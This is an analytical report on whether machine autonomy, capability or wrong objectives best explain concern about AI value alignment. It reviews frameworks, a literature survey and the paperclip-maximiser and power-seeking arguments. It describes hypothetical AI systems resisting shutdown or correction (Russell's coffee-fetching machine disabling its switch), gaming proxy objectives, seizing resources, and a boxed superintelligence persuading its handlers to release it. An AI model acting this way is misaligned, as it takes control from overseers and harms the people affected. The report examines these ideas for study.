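# Is Machine Autonomy or Capability the Main Reason to Worry about AI Value Alignment?

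## What autonomy, capability and a wrong objective mean

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values or intentions. Definitions differ on whether autonomy is part of the problem. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, a paper on robots capable of open-ended learning, describes the problem as keeping the activities and goals of autonomous systems in line with human values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, without mentioning autonomy. A spam filter that follows fixed rules has no alignment problem under the narrower definition, but under the broader one it has a small problem whenever it discards mail its owner wanted.

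Researchers also give different reasons for working on value alignment. Some point to the growing autonomy of AI systems, which one literature review found to be a prominent driver of concern. Others point to growing capability, scale, or the wrong objectives that people give these systems. These terms overlap in ordinary use, so we need to define them before comparing the reasons.

### The terms, applied to an email assistant

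Suppose an office installs an AI assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. Its operational autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step. The assistant has little autonomy if a clerk reads and sends every draft, and a good deal if the drafts go out automatically. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades autonomy by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, usually with tools.) The essay treats the grade as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action ranks low.

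In this report, operational autonomy means how much a system is actually allowed to do without human approval. It is easy to confuse with the ability to operate autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of whether people could lose control of AI, lists "great ability to operate autonomously" among the capabilities that matter. A system can have that ability even if its owner insists on approving everything it does.

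Autonomy over ends is the ability to choose or revise one's own final goals, not only the means to goals that others set. Van Lier and colleagues describe several steps towards it. At the lowest, a system finds its own strategy for an assigned goal. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer or user defines a reward signal, and the system discovers by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A more advanced system also breaks the assigned task into sub-goals of its own. Open-ended learners go further and generate signals of novelty or surprise that lead them to new goals, though people still gave them the overall task of learning as much as possible. Setting final goals lies beyond all of these steps. Van Lier and colleagues reserve it for "human or full autonomy" and leave it aside, while philosophers in Kant's tradition hold that autonomy requires a will that gives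 itself its own law. The email assistant cannot set its own final goals, but it can still cause trouble. Van Lier and colleagues note that delegated tasks can go badly even if no system ever selects its own objectives.

Some authors use "autonomy" to mean both that a system is free from outside control and that it generates its own goals and means. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary the two together as a single quality, self-directedness, so they cannot easily show which one influenced participants.

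Capability is how well a system can do tasks, regardless of what it is permitted to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one philosophical account, in which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the definition does not require the system to have intentions. For the assistant, capability is the quality of the replies it can write.

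Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a system has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses email as an example. A system capable of writing messages can communicate by email only if it has access to the infrastructure for sending and receiving them. A more worrying example from the same work is access to creating cloud accounts and managing credentials, which would let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

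Goal misspecification means giving a system an objective that differs from what people want. The office wants its correspondents to get useful answers, but usefulness is hard to count, so it might tell the assistant to keep the number of unanswered messages low. That number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the assistant could bring it to zero by sending everybody a curt acknowledgement. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the more autonomous an assistant is, the greater the potential for accidents from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions. On their account, autonomy makes a wrong instruction more dangerous but does not produce it.

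"Scale" also has two meanings. Training scale is the computation and data that developers use to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws, which are systematic relationships between such inputs and performance, so training scale is both a cause and a rough predictor of capability. Deployment scale is the number of people or decisions that a system affects. It can be enormous even for a model that cost very little to train.

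Each of these can change without the others. If the office drops the approval step, operational autonomy rises but the model stays the same. If it switches to a better model and keeps the approval step, only capability rises. Access to the staff calendar adds an affordance, a new target changes the objective, and a rollout from one office to a thousand changes the deployment scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a highly autonomous agent with almost no affordances. It runs in the background all day and processes large volumes of sums without supervision, but its only tool is a calculator.

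### How researchers score capability and autonomy

Two frameworks turn these distinctions into scales. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates capability by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is measured against people. The levels above "No AI" are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general. For example, the paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman and narrow, and the 2023 ChatGPT as Emerging and general.

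Autonomy is rated separately from capability, on a scale of six levels. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Capability "unlocks" the higher levels, in the framework's term, but doesn't determine which level people choose. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learner drivers and examiners will need cars that don't drive themselves.

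The framework is less helpful for deciding what to worry about, because it links misalignment to both high autonomy and high capability and so can't show which is responsible. Morris and colleagues give example risks for each autonomy level and list misalignment only at level 5, but they expect only Exceptional or Superhuman general systems to unlock that level. They also say that deception in pursuit of a misspecified goal is most likely to emerge at those same two capability levels.

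Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, rated on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Its score combines how much the agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are. An agent with tightly constrained powers in the physical world therefore scores 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that works only through human intermediaries. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct goal to many sub-goals that the agent must balance and order. Generality is the breadth of tasks the agent can handle, rated by degree, whereas Morris and colleagues use only two classes.

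Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
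| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same score for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than the chatbot. These systems are old now, but the pattern does not depend on their age.

This scheme has no separate dimension for capability, which is spread over efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy also includes affordances and deployment scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent's efficacy jumps when it is built into services with hundreds of millions of users. The autonomy scale leaves out autonomy over ends, which comes closest to appearing at the top of the goal complexity scale, where an agent can generate its own goal structures without limit. The dimensions are scored separately but are not independent, since better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal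 complexity. Neither framework has a scale for whether the objective is the right one, so an assistant with a foolish target and one with a sensible target could have identical profiles.

### Three meanings of "main driver"

The claim that autonomy, or capability, is the main driver of the alignment problem can mean at least three things.

A claim about the main reason to worry may be about the source of departures, meaning what makes a system depart from what people want. In the office example, this is the target of few unanswered messages. The claim may instead be about the source of harm, meaning what makes a departure damaging or hard to correct. Here the missing approval step matters more, because a clerk who read the drafts would have caught the curt replies. Corrigibility, a system's acceptance of being corrected or shut down, also belongs here. Or the claim may be about the motive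 for research, meaning what moves people to study the problem. The office manager may have started to worry after reading a news story about runaway agents, and the story would explain the worry whatever the fault in the assistant turned out to be.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly distinguishes a system's capabilities, which could let it behave in ways that make it uncontrollable, from its propensities, which indicate whether it would use them that way. The review also separates alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable by its developer, but sufficient safety measures might still keep an unaligned one in check. In that case, a source of departures exists but little harm follows. According to the review, it is disputed whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system.

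Reading researchers' papers can establish what motivates their research. But a count of papers is weak evidence about the sources of departures and of harm, which are facts about AI systems. Each case below is therefore judged separately on each meaning, because the same case can point to the objective as the source of departures and to autonomy as the source of harm.

### Why no factor has a fixed share

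A small calculation helps with the source of harm. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real system. Suppose that

harm = departures per decision × unreviewed decisions × damage per departure.

Suppose the email assistant goes wrong once in a thousand replies and sends 1,000 replies a month that nobody checks. If each bad reply takes the office 10 hours to repair, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 × 10 = 10 hours a month. A worse objective would mostly raise how often the assistant goes wrong. More operational autonomy or a larger deployment raises the number of unreviewed decisions, and more affordances raise the damage it can do each time it goes wrong.

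Doubling any one factor doubles the harm to 20 hours, and setting any one to zero removes it. So it makes no sense to say that autonomy accounts for, say, 60 per cent of the 10 hours. When two factors increase together, their shares of the added harm depend on which is counted first. If the rate and the number of unreviewed decisions both double, harm rises from 10 hours to 40. If the rate is counted first, it adds 10 hours and the unreviewed decisions add 20; if the decisions are counted first, they add 10 and the rate adds 20. It does make sense to ask which factor changed most between two situations, or which would be easiest to reduce.

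The calculation treats the factors as independent, but capability probably affects all of them. A more capable assistant makes fewer ordinary mistakes, though it may also be better at finding ways to satisfy a bad proxy. It can do more damage when it goes wrong if it has the right access, and people delegate more to a system that works well.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's programming agent, Claude Code, provides some evidence for the last point. New users had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures show delegation rising with experience and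 alongside success, but they do not isolate the effect of capability. The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly across the release of new models, though they should have jumped if capability were the only cause. Experienced users also kept monitoring the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of the review had moved from before the action to during it.

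Still, even moderate delegation can outweigh a real improvement. Suppose the office gets a better model that halves the rate of departures to 0.0005, and the staff, pleased with it, let 4,000 replies a month go out unchecked. The harm is now 0.0005 × 4,000 × 10 = 20 hours, twice what it was. The extra capability therefore cuts the harm to 5 hours if we hold delegation fixed, but raises it to 20 if we count the staff's response.

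## What 172 research papers give as their reason for concern

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons for concern about value alignment given in 172 papers. They judged autonomy to be one of the most prominent, followed closely by the spread of AI through society.

### How the review worked

McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. The main search combined phrases such as "value alignment", "alignment problem" and "human preference" with a term for AI. A second search covered virtue ethics and the social contract, and a third covered systems with many interacting agents. They report 734 results from the three searches, though the figures in their appendix (535, 138 and 53) add up to 726.

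The team screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 128 papers. It found another 75 in those papers' bibliographies and added the 44 that seemed relevant enough, for a total of 172. The team coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then applied narrower criteria and coded the remaining 85 in full.

One person did all the coding, which means marking passages and attaching a short label that describes each one. The coder started without a list of labels and added new ones while reading. The team then grouped the labels into categories and the categories into six themes, one of which covers the motivations for value alignment research.

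McKinlay and colleagues made a word cloud, a picture in which more frequent words appear larger, from the passages on motivation. They merged synonyms and showed the top 15 terms. "Autonomous" came first, but only after they had excluded words for what a system should be like, such as "moral", "values" and "aligned", and words for the parts of a system, such as "systems", "human" and "machines". Excluding these words is reasonable up to a point, since a paper on value alignment will use the word "values" whatever its motive. They based their judgement about autonomy on both the cloud and their reading of the passages. They give no figure in their discussion for how far ahead "autonomous" was.

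### Three risks and a close rival

McKinlay and colleagues break the worry about autonomy down into three risks: unpredictability, resistance to correction, and effects on human values.

Unpredictability arises because designers cannot foresee every situation that an agent will meet. As people give an agent more autonomy, it can reach more situations by more routes, until nobody can consider them all. For example, an agent that chooses among 10 actions at every step has 1,000 possible courses over three steps and 10 billion over ten. A person who approves each step can examine one choice at a time instead of having to trust the agent over all 10 billion courses. The review also classes reward hacking as a form of unpredictability, where an agent scores well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend.

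Resistance to correction is the opposite of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues introduced the worry in 2015 that a sufficiently intelligent agent may not respond to attempts to correct it or shut it down. If the agent predicts that a shutdown would lower its score on the objective it is maximising, it has a reason to avoid being shut down. This might do little damage if the objective is harmless, but an agent with a bad objective would be hard to stop.

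Machines can affect human values. One example is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, in which people become worse at moral judgement after dealing with autonomous agents for a long time. Misaligned agents could also reinforce outdated values or push people towards values they would not otherwise have chosen.

The only other reason nearly as common as autonomy was that AI has become embedded in society. Most papers that raised it assumed that people would hand higher-stakes decisions to AI systems. Sison and Redín, whose work is in the sample, called this an "inevitability" argument and disputed it. The two reasons are hard to separate, and some papers gave both. Behdadi and Munthe, for example, cited the growing range of industries using autonomous agents and the agents' growing autonomy. Both trends also increase the number of decisions that nobody checks.

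Other reasons came up less often or received less discussion. In some papers, the concern was that a small group would decide which values go into a powerful system and so gain enormous influence over everybody else. Others cited safety, trust or fairness.

McKinlay and colleagues also considered two explanations that compete with autonomy, and ranked neither first. The first is superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people. About a quarter of the papers in the first round of coding cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for arguing that such a machine could escape human control. Even so, the team wrote that superintelligence should not be seen as "fully, or even largely representative of the problem". They argued that the risk comes from an agent's impact on outcomes, not its capacity for thought. This is a good argument against treating high intelligence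 as a requirement for misalignment, because a crude system can affect many people. It is a weaker argument against capability in general, since a more capable system can usually have a greater impact.

The other explanation is goal misspecification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attributed the whole alignment problem to difficulties in expressing goals. McKinlay and colleagues called it "too reductionist" to treat misspecification as the sole root, although they thought it deserved continued attention and that some of it seemed inevitable. They did not argue the point at length there, but other parts of the review suggest their reasoning. A recommender system may be well aligned with a social media user who wants entertainment, then become misaligned when the user decides to spend less time scrolling, even though nobody specified the wrong goal at the start. A defender of the misspecification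 view could answer that the goal is wrong now, and that failing to update it is also misspecification. How much the explanation covers therefore depends partly on how broadly we define misspecification.

### Does the finding hold up?

The team selected papers partly for the word "autonomous", which it later counted. The word was one of five alternative terms for AI in the main search. That alone would not matter much, because the search would also have found papers that used "artificial intelligence". The inclusion criteria matter more, because a paper passed the full-text check only if it discussed the challenge of getting humans and "autonomous systems" to act in aligned ways.

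How much this biased the sample depends on how strictly the team applied its criterion. If it required real autonomy, it excluded papers about systems that only advise people, and autonomy is prominent partly because of that selection. If it counted almost any AI system as autonomous, the criterion did little to bias the sample, but the word "autonomous" is then less informative. Computer scientists often use "autonomous agent" as a general name for what they study, which makes "autonomous" a label much like "machines", a word the team left out of its ranking. The looser reading seems more likely to me because the review's examples include recommender systems and art generators.

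The narrower criteria skewed the sample in a different way. Before coding papers in full, the team dropped those on AI governance or on a single value such as fairness. A paper on biased lending software would probably describe the danger as a bad measure applied to many people, with little discussion of autonomy. The effect is only partial because the team had already coded these papers' introductions in the first round.

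Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. An introduction might use the phrase "autonomous agent" 20 times and state only once that the real danger is a badly chosen reward. A word count would then favour autonomy by 20 to 1, even though the paper gives a different reason. Reading the passages carefully should correct for this, and the team did read them, but only one person coded them, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. This matters because the two leading motives are close together and often appear in the same sentence. A count of how many papers gave each reason would have helped, but the discussion of motives does not include one.

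The biggest difficulty is what McKinlay and colleagues mean by autonomy in their review. To summarise the concern, they quote a passage from *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, in which Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) name three things that make alignment harder and the side effects of unaligned behaviour larger: how intelligent the agent is, how many kinds of action it can take, and how wide a field people use it in. The list does not include operational autonomy. The first item is capability, the second is closest to affordances, and the third is closest to generality or the range of deployment.

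Suppose the email assistant becomes much cleverer, gains access to the company's bank account and customer records, and starts to work for the legal and personnel departments as well as for sales. It now scores higher on all three counts, but if a clerk still approves every action, its operational autonomy hasn't changed. The abstract of the same paper also opens by giving the improving capabilities of AI systems as the reason to constrain what they do.

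The review's finding is about autonomy only in the broad sense that many people give the word, a wider choice of actions. That sense includes much of what other researchers call capability or access. The three risks also involve more than autonomy. Unpredictability does grow when nobody checks each step, but resistance to correction presupposes a "sufficiently intelligent" agent, and a chatbot that can only talk could still change its users' values if they talked to it often enough.

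The review covers papers published up to November 2023, before programming agents such as Claude Code existed. McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations in these papers relied on simulations or theoretical proofs. In one simulation, an agent had to learn to put a bag of rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it into another agent's path. Authors who worried about autonomy were therefore mostly anticipating a problem, and their views aren't evidence of how today's agents behave. The sample also leaves out much of what practitioners think, because Scopus omits most computer science workshops and many conferences, and the team excluded the non-academic platforms where people in industry discuss alignment.

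Computer scientists who wrote about value alignment before the end of 2023 often gave growing autonomy, broadly understood, as a reason for concern. The selection criteria alone don't explain this, because they required papers to discuss autonomous systems but not to treat autonomy as the danger. The evidence is too weak to rank autonomy above the spread of AI through society, and it concerns only the motive for research.

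### Direct statements of the motive

Some researchers have explicitly given autonomy as their reason for concern. Their statements don't depend on anyone's coding, but a few quotations can't show how common the view is.

Rosalind Picard, who wrote *Affective Computing* (1997), a book about computers and emotion, makes one of the plainest statements in MIT Media Lab's *Teaching robots right from wrong*, that machines need moral standards more as they gain freedom. On this view, the need for alignment rises by degrees with freedom, with no threshold below which it disappears. "Freedom" could mean either that nobody checks the machine or that it has more options to choose from, so the remark has some of the same ambiguity as the review.

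Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, gave a similar reason but also cited capability. They argued that machines would need ethical routines of their own as they became more sophisticated and better able to function autonomously in different environments. Their main example was the driverless train, which might one day have to choose whom to hit. They also described a real case in which Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When Allen then tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer judged the purchase suspicious and flagged the account. A person at the company reviewed the decision and removed the flag only after Allen complained by phone. The computer did not need great intelligence to cause this trouble, because it was allowed to act before anyone reviewed its decision.

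The best-known statement is principle 10 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers. It calls on designers to ensure that the goals and behaviour of "highly autonomous AI systems" align with human values for as long as the systems operate. Capability appears separately, in principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The Institute reports that at least 90% of the participants supported each principle on the final list.

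Conn (2017), in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, found that several signatories supported the principle for different reasons, so that level of agreement doesn't necessarily show a consensus that autonomy is what matters. Toby Walsh wanted to delete "highly", because even "a lowly autonomous system" should be aligned. Francesca Rossi would have extended the principle to systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to a human. If Rossi is right, alignment matters even where operational autonomy is close to zero. Stuart Russell attributed the danger to a wrong objective, using the example of King Midas, who only wanted to be rich but asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that.

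Van Lier and colleagues give a recent version of the motive. They describe autonomous systems' ability to decide and act by themselves as both their most promising and their most dangerous feature. It lets people delegate more tasks, but a system may carry out those tasks in ways that people dislike or that harm them. Value alignment appeals to van Lier and colleagues because it redirects a system's autonomy without reducing it. If it worked, people could keep the benefits of delegation even when they couldn't predict what the system would do.

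However, autonomy plays little part in van Lier and colleagues' explanation of why alignment with a set of human values will always be imperfect. They give four difficulties: who has the authority to choose the values, which values to choose, how to follow values as they change, and how to encode them in a machine. All four would also arise for a system that only gave advice. A hospital that wanted software to recommend which patients to treat first would still have to decide whose idea of fairness to use and how to express it. Van Lier and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a reason to care about misalignment, but they attribute misalignment mostly to the values themselves and the difficulty of specifying them.

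Gabriel and colleagues give two reasons for concern. The first is the power of AI systems, meaning that people increasingly use them to make high-stakes decisions. The second is that the systems are increasingly autonomous. From these two reasons together, they conclude that AI is becoming more capable. They conflate the stakes of a decision, the freedom to make it and the ability to make it well. Their account is probably closer to how most researchers think than any single-factor explanation, but it doesn't show which factor matters most.

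The papers' examples of misalignment that has already occurred come from criminal justice, policing, healthcare, welfare, mortgage lending and employment. Many of the algorithms in these fields produce a score or recommendation, and an official or manager decides what to do with it, so autonomy is at most a small part of what went wrong in those cases.

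## The paperclip maximiser and whether danger needs a will of its own

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine far more intelligent than any human and beyond anyone's control, which puts it at the opposite extreme from the scoring algorithms used in courts and mortgage lending. The machine never chooses its goal, though people sometimes remember the story as one about a machine that develops a will of its own.

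Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a well-meaning team of programmers whose big design mistake gives a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

The paperclip maximiser has no autonomy over ends, since its programmers set its final goal by accident and it keeps that goal permanently. It has complete operational autonomy, because it converts the Earth without needing anyone's approval. It is extremely capable and not at all corrigible. Bostrom doesn't say which affordances, such as tools or permissions, it starts with, but it could presumably get any it lacked.

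We can change one feature of the example at a time to see what each contributes. If the control software of an ordinary factory had the same goal, it might overfill the warehouse before the manager shut the software down. If the superintelligence had a good goal, it might cure diseases and end poverty without supervision, as Bostrom hoped. And if an engineer had to approve every step of the superintelligence's paperclip plan, the engineer would presumably refuse to let it dismantle the city.

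Bostrom doubted that this sort of supervision would work, because even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. A sufficiently capable system could therefore gain operational autonomy that nobody granted. But more autonomy doesn't make a system more capable, since factory software gets no cleverer when the manager stops checking it.

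In this story, the departures come from the programmers' mistake, while the harm comes mainly from capability, which lets the machine pursue its goal at everyone's expense and makes supervision unreliable. Capability is also why Bostrom raised the problem. He thought initial goals matter so much because a superintelligence might become unstoppable. He calls such a machine an "autonomous agent", but only in the sense that it takes initiative and makes its own plans. All of this follows from how Bostrom set up the story, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a machine is or which factor matters most in real systems.

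### The argument behind the story

Bostrom (2012) supplied the reasoning in two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom compares this with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anybody to act without some desire. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals a developer is likely to produce.

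According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, which makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

A modest final goal offers less protection than we might expect. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it maximises expected utility, meaning that it always picks the option with the best average result as measured by that goal. It can never be certain that all 32 meet the specification, so it could keep testing them and gathering resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

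As Tarsney reconstructs it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the argument from these theses to catastrophe runs roughly like this:

1. A very intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
2. Before developers release a system, it is hard for them to be confident that they have given it the goals they want.
3. Power is useful for most final goals, so capable agents tend to seek it by default.
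4. A superhumanly capable agent that sought power would put humanity in catastrophic danger.

Therefore, building such agents is catastrophically risky.

None of the premises refers to consciousness, malice or a will. The machine needs to be an agent, but its final goal can come entirely from people.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, also argues, in simpler terms, that the danger is competence at pursuing the wrong objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a machine that has to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody programmed it to value survival. In another of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person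 tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. A less competent system with the same objective could not have done this.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the cancer example assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. Thorstad adds that systems trained on a broad range of material are less likely to learn a crude wrong goal than the simple game-playing agents in many published examples.

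This is a good objection to the idea that people will always have to state goals as literal formulas, and it suggests that capability can reduce some kinds of misalignment. But the model's answer mainly shows that it understood what people value. The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that understands human values perfectly and isn't motivated by them. To find out whether a system is motivated by them, we would have to watch what it does when it could complete a task by taking a harmful shortcut.

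### Do most goals lead to power?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), challenges the third premise. Bostrom's thesis claims that power would be useful to have and that agents are therefore likely to pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to pursue a billion dollars because doing so would take time and might fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

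Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build computers. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026 without any such takeover. One case can't refute a claim about what agents tend to do, but it illustrates Gallow's point that seizing resources is often not the best way to get a job done.

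Gallow tests the claim about pursuit with decision theory. Suppose we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants, so we treat its desires as a random draw. We have the same expectation of how much it wants each outcome, think it equally likely to want an outcome more or less than that, and can't infer how much it wants one outcome from how much it wants another. In a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a data centre and continuing to calculate digits of pi, it is then equally likely to prefer either.

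Some tendencies do appear when one choice leads to others. Suppose the machine is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has only a 1 in 10 chance of taking the first, so it is biased towards acts, such as waiting, that allow more choices later.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose a machine will later choose between outcomes A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. If it keeps its present desires, it can still pick whichever it likes better. In the simplest version, keeping them is the better choice if the higher of two random values beats a third, which happens two times in three. Gallow finds a mild bias towards acts that leave less to chance as well. In one illustration, the probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33%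 and 29%.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. A bias towards having further choices can even favour risking destruction. Suppose a machine can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of destruction and the same choice again if it survives. Roulette opens up more possible later choices, so random desires tend to favour it. An act can also remain very unlikely despite a bias towards it. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

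Tarsney replies that the thesis still has some truth in it. On Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent choose between A and B, and another lets it choose among A, B and C. An agent with random preferences likes C best one time in three, and then it chooses the larger set. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either position and picks at random, so overall it chooses the larger set with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Some resources, such as money or computing power, might help an agent whatever it wants. If a position improves an agent's prospects in this way, almost any agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

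But most real choices open up some options and close others, and then there may be no general answer to which position gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, worked through here with ten outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it is then sure to be happy, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. So we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

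The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than having it, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-total control. It is much less useful for agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength, for whom seeking power has serious drawbacks and often fails.

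If Tarsney is right, a goal-directed machine's incentive to seize power grows with what it could achieve, so it depends on the machine's capability and on how well others can resist. We then shouldn't expect every such machine to seize power as soon as it is unsupervised. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney gives a probability of catastrophe, since developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad adds that the argument needs agents that seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much more than a tendency to seek some power.

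### Wiener's two conditions and Samuel's answer

The debate about whether dangerous machines need a will is much older than the paperclip story. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines whose operation we cannot interfere with effectively. He warned that if we use one, we need to be certain that the purpose we give it is "the purpose which we really desire".

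In Wiener's warning, disaster follows only if the machine's purpose is wrong and we cannot interfere. His example was a machine that plans a war by playing it as a game. If the rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Generals who could review and reverse each move might be able to prevent this, and they wouldn't need to if the rules were right.

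The wrong purpose is goal misspecification. The inability to interfere is harder to classify, because it can come from operational autonomy or from capability. Perhaps nobody has the job of checking the machine's moves, or the machine acts too fast for its supervisors to step in, which was the case Wiener stressed. The machine might also be clever enough to get round its supervisors, like Bostrom's superintelligence on its isolated computer.

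Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal later that year. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules.

Samuel may well have been right about the machines of 1960, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on machines having a will. Like Samuel, Wiener assumed that people put the purpose into the machine, but he worried that they would put in the wrong one. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to what Bostrom later called instrumental goals. A war machine that sacrificed the country for points would be deriving its subsidiary intentions exactly as Samuel described.

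Samuel also claimed that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. A program does follow its instructions, but people can put things in without knowing it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that even a simple switch has a degree of freedom. In a large network of switches these degrees of freedom multiply, and a system that learns can succeed or fail in ways that surprise its designers. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that intelligence and autonomy together create new problems of alignment and control. The autonomy they describe comes in degrees and doesn't require a will.

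Bruiger's self-published essay *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) makes a modern version of Samuel's case. Bruiger holds that only true agents, which produce and maintain themselves as organisms do, have goals of their own. On this view, other machines have no concept of their own existence, so they won't protect it unless somebody tells them to. Bruiger thinks Russell's coffee example skips a step, because the machine must also have an instruction to optimise, meaning that it should let nothing obstruct its goal. Bruiger favours building limited tools instead of agents, and other researchers have developed designs without agency in more detail.

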